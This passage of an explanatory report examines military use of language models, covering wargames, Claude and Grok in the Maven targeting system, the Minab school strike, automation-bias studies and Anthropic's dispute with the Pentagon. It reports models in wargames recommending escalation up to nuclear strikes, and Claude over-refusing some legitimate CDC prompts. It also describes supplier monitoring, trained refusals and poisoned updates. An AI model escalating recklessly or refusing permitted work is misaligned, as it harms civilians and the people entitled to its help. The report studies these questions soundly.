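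Neither officer has written anything false, but the word "seizure" makes a forceful answer more likely, and the deadline makes waiting look like a failure to act. Each officer sees only one answer, so neither has reason to suspect that it depended on the wording. A staff could check for this by asking the question in three or four ways. If the recommendation changes each time, the officers know that the facts in the report don't settle the matter.

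### What the games can show about real staffs

None of these experiments can predict how often a model would give reckless advice in a real headquarters. Each result depends on the prompt and the rules as well as the model, and Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that different instructions could have made their models more or less aggressive. A staff that asked for peaceful options first might see quite different behaviour. Rivera and colleagues also suggest that the models may have learned from academic writing that covers how crises escalate more than how they end, though nobody has tested this.

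Another objection is that games lack real stakes, but this may apply more to the people than to the models. An expert can take risks in a game that they would not take with real sailors on board. A model receives text and has nothing to lose in either case. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real consequences, and did not mention a simulation. In a real crisis, the text would be longer, messier and full of details that no game designer had thought of. Researchers would learn far more from comparing a model's advice with events in a real operation, such as the war with Iran, than from another game.

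In support roles, models advise the people who make the decisions. This is a strong objection to applying the results of Rivera and colleagues or Payne directly, because their models acted as governments and nobody could overrule them. A commander would reject a proposal for a nuclear strike over a border dispute. The other three studies asked models for recommendations but didn't test what a human commander would do with them.

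Advice still shapes the decision, because a commander usually chooses from the options that the staff presents. Suppose the model proposes escorting the barge out with armed boats, boarding the patrol boat, or blocking the river. A cautious commander picks the escort and feels restrained, although all three options involve force and none is as simple as a phone call. Software that ranks 300 options and shows the top three has discarded 99% of them. Rivera and colleagues warn that automation bias could leave the model effectively making the decisions, even if a human formally makes them.

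A staff can reduce this risk by writing its own courses of action before reading the model's, and by requiring at least one option that uses no force. Both precautions use up some of the time the software saved. A staff with an hour to decide will be tempted to skip them, and Payne's games with deadlines suggest that a model's advice may also become more aggressive under time pressure.

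## Claude in the Maven system: from summaries to targets

US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, used software called the Maven Smart System to plan its air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The data company Palantir builds Maven, which gained access to Claude, Anthropic's language model, in late 2024. The chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship had to go through a written report before anyone planned to act on it, but in Maven, analysts can read summaries and commanders can choose targets in the same program.

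### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to sort drone footage with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, Maven's three core functions are now to generate targets, match munitions to them, and assess the damage after a strike.

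To generate targets, Maven compares military databases with imagery, intercepted signals and public material. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that commanders can ask for a list of targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank the results by importance. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that Maven also identifies the unit best placed to attack each target and proposes a direction of attack and a munition. After the attack, Maven can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

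Suppose the database holds the location of a coastal radar, and a satellite image from this morning shows its antenna. Maven lists the radar with its coordinates and suggests a missile and a ship within range to fire it. After the strike, analysts compare new images with the old ones. If the antenna is still standing, the radar goes back on the list.

American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, according to The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), which carried a Washington Post report. The total reached 5,500 by 11 March, and the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days.

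### What Claude did inside it

Accounts of Claude's role differ, largely because reporters often treat Maven and Claude as one system. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reported that Maven suggested targets, ranked them and gave their precise coordinates, and that pairing it with Claude had sped up the campaign. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* cited a source familiar with the military's use of Claude, who said its main task was sifting and summarising large numbers of intelligence reports.

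Defense One calls Claude an add-on because Maven's tools for combining data and assessing damage are older than any large language model. It describes Claude as something like an interface that helps the other parts work together. Palantir's own demonstrations fit this description. In one, which NDTV describes based on a report by Wired, the system alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite data, and the analyst then asks a chatbot about it.

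The different kinds of software make different mistakes:

| Task | Kind of software | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Finding vehicles and buildings in images | Image recognition | A water truck labelled as a missile launcher |
| Storing known sites and their coordinates | Database | An old label that nobody has corrected |
| Summarising reports and answering questions | Language model | A dropped "possibly", or a detail that no report contains |
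| Matching weapons to targets | Planning software, perhaps through a chat window | A weapon that doesn't suit the target or the weather |

An accuracy figure for one row does not measure the others. Air Force Times puts Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60%, which measures image recognition, not Claude. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* makes a related mistake when it credits Claude with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day. That is the number of targets American forces struck. An earlier Decoder article cited the Post's figure of hundreds of suggestions from the whole system.

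Claude most likely read and summarised documents, answered questions and helped officers use Maven's other tools. This is mostly support work, but an officer who asks Claude for points of interest near a naval base may be looking for something to attack. Identifying a point of interest is therefore closer to creating a target than the officials' wording suggests.

### How support becomes targeting

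**Someone reuses a summary.** A sentence written as background could end up in a target file, as in the earlier port example. No public record shows that this has happened with a sentence Claude wrote. The best evidence that it could happen is the ship episode, in which a chatbot's answer about cargo set off preparations for a boarding. In Iran, Claude was reportedly used mainly to produce this kind of summary for intelligence staff during a bombing campaign.

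**Maven handles both summaries and targeting.** Stanley told the Palantir conference that officers used to consult eight or nine systems but could now identify a target, choose a course of action and carry it out "all from one system". In a sworn statement in June, he listed targeting, intelligence, readiness and recruitment among the work Maven does with Grok's help. A shared platform reduces retyping and the errors it causes, but an officer who had to copy a paragraph from one system to another at least saw where it came from. In a single program, a summary and a target record can appear side by side in the same typeface, and a support tool can become a targeting tool without the military buying or installing anything new.

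**Faster output leaves less time per review.** The arithmetic is simple:

minutes per target = reviewers × minutes each one works ÷ number of targets

As the number of targets grows, reviewers have less time to check each one. For example, 50 hypothetical reviewers working 12-hour shifts would have 36 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, but about seven minutes for each of 5,000. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day. Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, quoted in The Debrief (2026), wrote that Central Command claimed to be generating 1,000 an hour. At that rate, a single day would produce 24,000 targets, nearly twice as many as American forces struck in 38 days and too many to review properly.

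Three people who know the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting, given the speed and scale of the operation. Defense One goes further, concluding from the strike on a school in Minab that Maven's speed overwhelmed the staff's ability to verify targets. That may be right, but staff can also skip checks when their software is slow, and the commanders' wish to have many targets ready for the first day would have put pressure on them even without Maven.

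### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. Teachers had been phoning parents to collect their children because bombs were falling on Tehran.

The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. Satellite images that the New York Times examined show that a fence separating the two went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers near the building disappeared, and the school gained three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls.

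The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of possible targets, each with an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. The DIA's data still labelled the school building as a military target, and officers at Central Command used that data to create the coordinates for the strike. Officers are supposed to check old DIA information against material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery. The preliminary American investigation could not yet explain why nobody had done so.

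One analyst had noticed the change years earlier and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. That tool had no link to the official target database, MIDB, so the note never reached commanders. According to The Decoder, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times, MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB.

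A missing connection can't explain everything, though, because staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026), Hegseth was asked for a detailed analysis of why the analyst's concerns went unheeded while the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". The imagery that staff used was reportedly seven years old, but the fence and a play area were already there when it was taken, so a close look should have raised doubts.

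CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, July) cites sources who said senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of them said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were alerts built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. If these accounts are right, the software prompted people to check again and they went ahead anyway, which makes the failure look worse. It is not clear whether the alerts appeared in Maven itself.

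American doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Nobody has established whether Central Command vetted the school.

The Pentagon also had fewer people working to prevent such mistakes. Hegseth had cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a Pentagon office that was updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped this work and that people already knew the lists were out of date. The Intercept (2026) reported that Central Command's own civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. A better-staffed office might still have missed this school.

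Outdated records led to civilian deaths long before language models. In 1999 the CIA used old maps to give the Air Force a target in Belgrade, which the agency believed was a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was the Chinese embassy, and the strike killed three people. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's staff were "spread thin".

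### Counting the dead

Published death tolls for Minab vary, and some seem to cover different groups of victims. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) gives the most careful count, from Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians and spent months identifying victims by name.

| Who gave the count | Where it appeared | Dead |
|---|---|---|
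| Airwars | Associated Press | 157 to 168, with 123 children and 34 adults named |
| Iranian state media | Associated Press | 168 in total |
| Iranian state media | Cohen | 168 children and 14 adults |
| Iranian officials | The New York Times | At least 175, most of them children |
| Los Angeles Times | The Decoder | About 120 children |

The count of 168 children is hard to reconcile with Airwars' findings. If at most 168 people died and 34 of them were adults, no more than 134 were children. Someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children. The Airwars range is the best available, but it could still change because of Iran's restrictions on reporters and families.

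The official investigation should settle some of this. A general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report in April, but Central Command held on to it. The military also did not order the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. An American official told CNN that the separate investigation replaced this stage. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

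### What is known about AI and the strike

American forces used Maven with Claude in the Iran campaign. The school was on an American target list, and the data behind its entry was out of date. There is no public evidence that Claude summarised a document about the school, recommended it as a target or ranked it. It is also unknown whether Maven suggested the building or held an entry that people had approved years before. Planners added hundreds of locations to the list in the weeks before the war, but a former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the building had not been on a list already.

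Investigators examined whether AI had caused the error. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that human error was more likely. This is the best evidence available, but the officials spoke early and some of them belonged to the organisation under investigation.

Some later accounts are more definite than the evidence allows. Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school "had been added to an AI-generated target list". The New York Times account of the preliminary findings describes old DIA data and doesn't mention such a list. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) refers to reports that AI helped in the operation, which is true of the campaign but unproven for this strike. Its main argument is that AI can make existing failures larger and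 more routine even when it didn't create them, and this doesn't depend on whether AI helped in this strike.

#### Would AI have caught the error?

People familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that AI would probably not have made this mistake. The school appeared in Iranian business listings, and an internet search would have found it. Software could also have compared old and new satellite images and marked the fence. But in the usual procedure Albergotti describes, reviewers look over the targets a day or two before a strike and request a computer comparison only if they notice something odd, so the software doesn't check targets whose problems they miss.

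Running the comparison on every target would be practical. Suppose software checked 13,000 targets against public maps and recent images and flagged 5% of them, leaving 650 for people to examine. At an hour each, 20 analysts could finish in about four working days. That extra work would have been modest compared with the "thousands of hours" that the Israeli military said the two countries had spent finding sites to strike.

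A warning helps only if someone acts on it. CNN's sources describe commanders bypassing warnings about old intelligence, and a better model might only have given them another warning to bypass. It would help more if the software removed a flagged target from the list until a named officer restored it.

#### Or would AI have spread it?

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, makes the opposite case in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026). She argues that bad data produces bad results, and that AI produces more of them, faster, and makes people more confident in them.

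Maven's three functions illustrate how this could work. If the database labelled a school as a naval building, a language model summarising the entry would write that the compound contains a naval building, which would be accurate to the source. Maven would then rank the building and suggest a missile. After the strike, an image would show a collapsed roof, so the damage assessment would record a success. Each step would have worked as designed, and the summary, ranking and damage report would all support the wrong label.

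Both readings can be true of the same model. It will repeat the error if it is given only the database entry, but a current model that also received the analyst's note, a business listing and last month's satellite image would very likely point out the contradiction. The disconnected databases matter so much because even a better model can't use a document it never receives.

### The sworn statement about Grok

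In June, several outlets reported that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had helped fire about 2,000 munitions at Iran. The claim came from an environmental lawsuit by the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, over gas turbines that power an xAI data centre and allegedly run without permits. On 15 June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the department argued that cutting the power would threaten AI that supports military operations. Stanley supplied a sworn statement in support.

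In the central passage, quoted by The Debrief, Stanley wrote that "MSS frontier workflows" (MSS is the Maven Smart System) had allowed American forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. He called this a testament to greater efficiency "made possible by the Grok Gov Model", the version of Grok for government.

Stanley therefore credited workflows in Maven with the strikes, and Grok with making them more efficient. He did not claim in this passage that Grok chose the targets, approved them or launched anything. A workflow might use Grok to summarise reports, draft orders or rank targets, and he didn't specify which. The Debrief went well beyond his words when it wrote that Grok had fired thousands of missiles. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* is closer, but "direct" still suggests more control than he described.

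Stanley, a senior official, listed targeting among the work that Grok supports in Maven, confirming under oath that the military used a commercial chat model in a targeting system. This statement is stronger evidence than most of the reporting on Claude, which relies on unnamed sources.

Stanley gave no dates for the 96 hours, so it is unclear how his account fits with CBS News's report in March that Claude was the only large AI system that had operated on the Pentagon's classified networks. If he meant the first four days of the war, either CBS was wrong about Claude or the workflows relied on Claude as well as Grok. If he meant a later period, Grok may have taken over some of Claude's work after the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal.

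Stanley's figures also can't show how much Grok contributed, because he gave no comparable figure for strikes without it. A rate of 2,000 targets every 96 hours is only a little above the military's average of about 1,830 over the first 12 days, though the average over the first 38 days was lower, at about 1,370. He was also trying to persuade a court that xAI's computers were essential to national security, which gave him a reason to credit Grok generously.

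### The case against commercial models in targeting

Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, object to any use of commercial models in this work. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), they argue that governments have focused on whether AI could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Meanwhile, armed forces were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance and finding targets, where mistakes can kill civilians now.

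Their first concern is that personal data in commercial models could help someone find targets. Developers train these models on huge collections of text that include information about real people, and no reliable method prevents this use. The models are also widely available, so an adversary can use them. Their second concern is that an attacker who plants misleading text on the web may influence a model during training, and that every military system built on that model would inherit the weakness. They conclude that armed forces may need to keep their AI systems, and personal data, separate from commercial models.

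The security argument for separating military models from commercial ones is strong, because a military can't inspect everything a commercial model learned from. But a model that a defence ministry trains on its own would probably be worse at reading and summarising, and so make more mistakes. Israel's Unit 8200 built its own model and trained it on the private calls of people, most of whom were not suspected of anything. Separation also would not have saved the school in Minab, because the false information came from the government's own database.

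### The Red Cross and the military's reply

In a submission to the United Nations, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, accepted that well-designed decision-support systems may help to reduce harm to civilians. It does not ask armies to give up these systems, but it says people must judge whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that judgement. The law binds the people who use a system, and a machine can't comply with it for them. In its published answers to common questions, the ICRC adds that AI should support human decisions rather than impair or replace them, and warns that AI could speed up war.

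The word "impair" sets the strictest requirement in that position. Software may impair the decision of a commander who approves each target by hand but sees only a ranked list and a short summary, even though it has not replaced the commander. Legal advice raises the same problem. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, notes reports that the military is even using AI to evaluate whether its targeting is legal. A lawyer could reasonably use a model to find the relevant rules, but a lawyer who signs the model's assessment without reading the evidence has not made the judgement that the ICRC requires.

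The military says humans approve every strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and when. A former senior defence official told the Post that staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. Anthropic's terms for government customers also required humans to make any decision on military targets.

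Human approval is a real safeguard against a model launching an attack on its own, which nothing suggests Claude or Grok did, but it protects much less against errors in a target's file. If one commander had personally approved all 1,000 targets on the first day, working 24 hours without a break, he or she would have had about 86 seconds for each. In practice, several officers share the work, and they approved many targets long before the war. But a building approved early can become a school before it is struck. The process that put the school in Minab on the target list and kept it there already included human approval.

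Responsibility also gets harder to trace as more of the work becomes automatic. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that several Western militaries require "appropriate" human involvement rather than strict control over each action. It argues that commanders and analysts must answer for mistakes even if nobody explicitly decided to strike a particular target. That principle is right, but applying it requires a record of who saw what, and the Pentagon has not yet published one for Minab.

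### Experiments on automation bias

Crootof argues that a human in the loop is not enough, and cites the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people after its Aegis combat system labelled the plane as a fighter. She treats this as automation bias, because the crew accepted the label despite other evidence. It is not a clear example, because Navy investigators found that the ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. The crew accepted the wrong label and misread the correct altitude data, and both mistakes fitted the attack they expected.

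Experiments can separate these causes better. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook of the University of California, Merced, and his colleagues showed participants a rapid series of images, each with a symbol for an enemy or a civilian. Participants then had to remember which symbol had gone with one of the images and decide whether to fire a missile from a drone. After their first answer, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. The researchers had warned participants that the robot could be wrong.

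When the robot disagreed, the volunteers changed their answers in about two-thirds of cases. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time and their final ones about 50%, no better than chance. The volunteers were not soldiers. They saw each image for less than a second and could not look again, so it was sensible to defer to a second opinion. An analyst with a target file can recheck the evidence, but only if there is time.

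Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from a human analyst or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A military that offers its staff hour-long introductions to chatbots may therefore move some of them from distrust to overconfidence.

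These studies mostly measure what happens when a machine gives bad advice. In Minab, the danger may also have been that a system gave no warning that the building's use had changed. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka and colleagues, tested that problem in a simulated cockpit. When the automated aid failed to report an event, people who had the aid missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for people who had to watch the instruments themselves. Officers who get used to software that flags doubtful targets may similarly assume that an unflagged target is safe to strike.

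A common remedy is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook's volunteers did that and still deferred to the machine. A stricter procedure would also require anyone who changes their mind to cite a piece of evidence other than the machine's output. For a building on a target list, the reviewer could first open a dated image and write down what the building appears to be, then read its label.

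## Who sets the limits: the Anthropic dispute and downloadable models

On 27 February 2026, the day before the Iran campaign began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out, so American forces were still using an Anthropic model when the war began. They used it in Maven to summarise intelligence reports, which was not one of the two uses in dispute. Those were mass surveillance of Americans and lethal weapons that operate without human control, both of which Anthropic's terms prohibited.

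### What a supplier can control on a classified network

A supplier can limit military use through its usage policy, contract terms, refusals trained into the model, and monitoring. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how these controls worked for Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic made for national security customers.

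| Method | How it works | What Anthropic could see or do once Claude Gov was running |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Lists forbidden uses | See nothing; the customer had to comply voluntarily |
| Contract terms | Make the policy binding, or relax it for one customer | Object or end the contract, if it somehow learned of a breach |
| Trained refusals | Make the model likely to decline certain requests | Change them only by training a new model |
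| Monitoring | Separate software scores each prompt for risk | Nothing; it could not read the scores, and the software could not block a prompt |

Trained refusals work without any connection to the supplier, but they depend only on the text the model is given. An analyst's request to summarize 500 people's phone records could be worded the same way whether it was for a lawful foreign investigation or illegal spying on Americans. Strict refusals also block legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

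Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. Its two limits therefore depended on the Pentagon keeping its promises. Anthropic would have learned of a breach only from a contractor, a whistleblower or a newspaper.

### The demand for all lawful uses

Relations between the Pentagon and Anthropic were good until late 2025. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. When the two sides began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil that autumn, the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". According to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, officials complained that Anthropic had started with 25 pages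 of restrictions. Months of negotiation reduced the restrictions to two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limit on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for a use where a mistake could kill people. For the limit on surveillance, he argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

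Hegseth made the Pentagon's position general policy on 9 January 2026. His *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. It also set a goal of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release, and described moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. An official told the Times that the department has since integrated a version of Gemini four days after its release.

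Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, had two more specific complaints. He stated in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders expected the military to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. This is the Pentagon's best evidence, because no commander wants to wait for a software company's permission. But the military would have needed to call only for the two forbidden uses.

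The other complaint was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might cut off its software. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about ethics, the law or Claude's abilities. Before the ban, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

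Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

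### The ban and the two court rulings

After Trump's announcement, Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". In March, Judge Rita Lin of the district court in San Francisco pointed out in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* that even a company that used Claude to run its customer service chatbot could no longer be a defence contractor under this ban.

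Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, using two different laws. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "we are very close here". They did not reach a deal, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

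| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Law | Section 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, from 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
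| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin found that the government's entire justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the decision. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a war. By August the government had largely dropped that claim and was arguing that Anthropic might supply a poisoned update. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

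The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the other designation during what it called an active military conflict. Its September opinion is quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic had no kill switch, but reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't use models that "remain trapped in amber". The judges held that Anthropic's good intentions made no difference under the broader 2018 law.

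The majority is right that a customer who wants the newest model has to trust whoever trained it, but this is equally true of OpenAI, Google and xAI. If shaping a model's behaviour is enough to make a supplier a risk, the Secretary can choose which supplier to exclude, and can base that choice on its refusal of a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson similarly warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. She read the law as covering deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms.

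On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that supporters of a rehearing include Leon Panetta, a former CIA director. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands, and it is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

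### What the two limits left alone

Neither limit barred intelligence summaries, translation, logistics or planning. By January 2026 the policy for Pentagon work expressly allowed staff to analyse foreign intelligence, collect some kinds of intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. An analyst could have asked Claude about the Chinese ship's manifest without breaking any rule.

The surveillance limit protected Americans, so it would not have covered a project like Unit 8200's, in which an army translates the intercepted calls of a foreign population. The weapons limit applied to attacks without human control, but human officers approved the targets in Iran. A commander would meet that limit whether they had a minute or a day to approve a target.

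Anthropic's limits therefore addressed two serious possible abuses, but not the ordinary errors that have already put people at risk. The removal order came out of a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, but most of the people who had to change their tools were doing support work.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of Trump's ban. CBS News reported that OpenAI described three red lines: autonomous lethal weapons, mass surveillance of Americans, and high-stakes automated decisions. That is one more stated red line than Anthropic had.

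The contract wording is looser. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause that permits use for all lawful purposes and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The main Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI's limit largely repeats the Pentagon's own rule. OpenAI says the Pentagon can't loosen the limit by rewriting its policy, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed.

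OpenAI also kept more technical control than Anthropic had. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software and has security-cleared staff involved. If these safeguards work as described, OpenAI has a better chance of noticing a breach. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his employees, but he was writing about a rival that had just taken Anthropic's customer. Outsiders can't tell whether he is right without seeing the full contract and learning what the safety software blocks.

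Much less is public about the other two companies, Google and xAI. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Axios reported a year later that xAI had accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work. Neither company appears to have published its classified contract. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had "never raised" its concerns, and his strategy requires the all-lawful-uses clause in every contract, so both companies have presumably agreed to it.

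### Should a company or a government set the limits?

Hegseth compared Anthropic to Raytheon, which does not tell the military how to use the missiles it sells. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a department's budget, but neither can remove Amodei. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, that a commander can't plan with confidence if a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of an essential tool. A company can also change its policy whenever it likes, perhaps for commercial reasons.

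The missile comparison is weaker than it looks, because Raytheon does tell its customers what a missile can't do. If a seeker fails in heavy cloud, the manual should say so, and that warning isn't a veto. Anthropic's weapons limit was partly a warning of this kind, from the people who knew most about how Claude fails. Its surveillance limit was different, because whether the law gives Americans enough protection is a political judgement in which an AI company has no special expertise.

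But a company doesn't need special expertise to decline a sale. A piece in Lawfare argued that the government could have ended its contracts, declined to renew them, or told its main contractors not to use Anthropic on particular projects. That would have respected Anthropic's freedom to refuse and the Pentagon's freedom to buy elsewhere. The hardest step to defend is the government's further attempt to cut Anthropic off from customers with no connection to military software.

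"All lawful uses" also leaves much to the executive branch, whose own lawyers decide what is lawful, often in secret. It would be better for Congress to write limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. These limits would bind every supplier and every Secretary. A supplier's refusal is a poor substitute because it restrains the Pentagon only until a competitor agrees, which took a few hours in this case.

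### Microsoft's withdrawal from an Israeli unit

Unlike Anthropic, Microsoft could cut off a military customer's access to its services. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September the company's president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

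Smith explained that Microsoft's privacy commitments had prevented it from looking at the customer's files. It had instead checked its own business records, including how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands, and these supported parts of the reporting. But the nature of the data came to light only because journalists had sources inside the unit.

The withdrawal may not have stopped the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first article and, according to intelligence sources, planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Even so, Microsoft enforced a term against a military customer, which Anthropic never had the means to do. Microsoft later filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit.

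### Chinese military use of models anyone can download

No supplier can switch off an open-weight model, because the customer has the files. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by Chinese researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research institute. They had further trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They called the model ChatBIT and meant it to answer military questions and help gather and process intelligence. They hoped to use it later for planning and training. It is unclear from the paper whether any unit had adopted it.

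Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called the project unauthorised. It could do little more, because a laboratory in Beijing could download the model files without its permission. Within days, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. That permission mattered to American lawyers, and the US Army's CamoGPT has since run Meta's models too.

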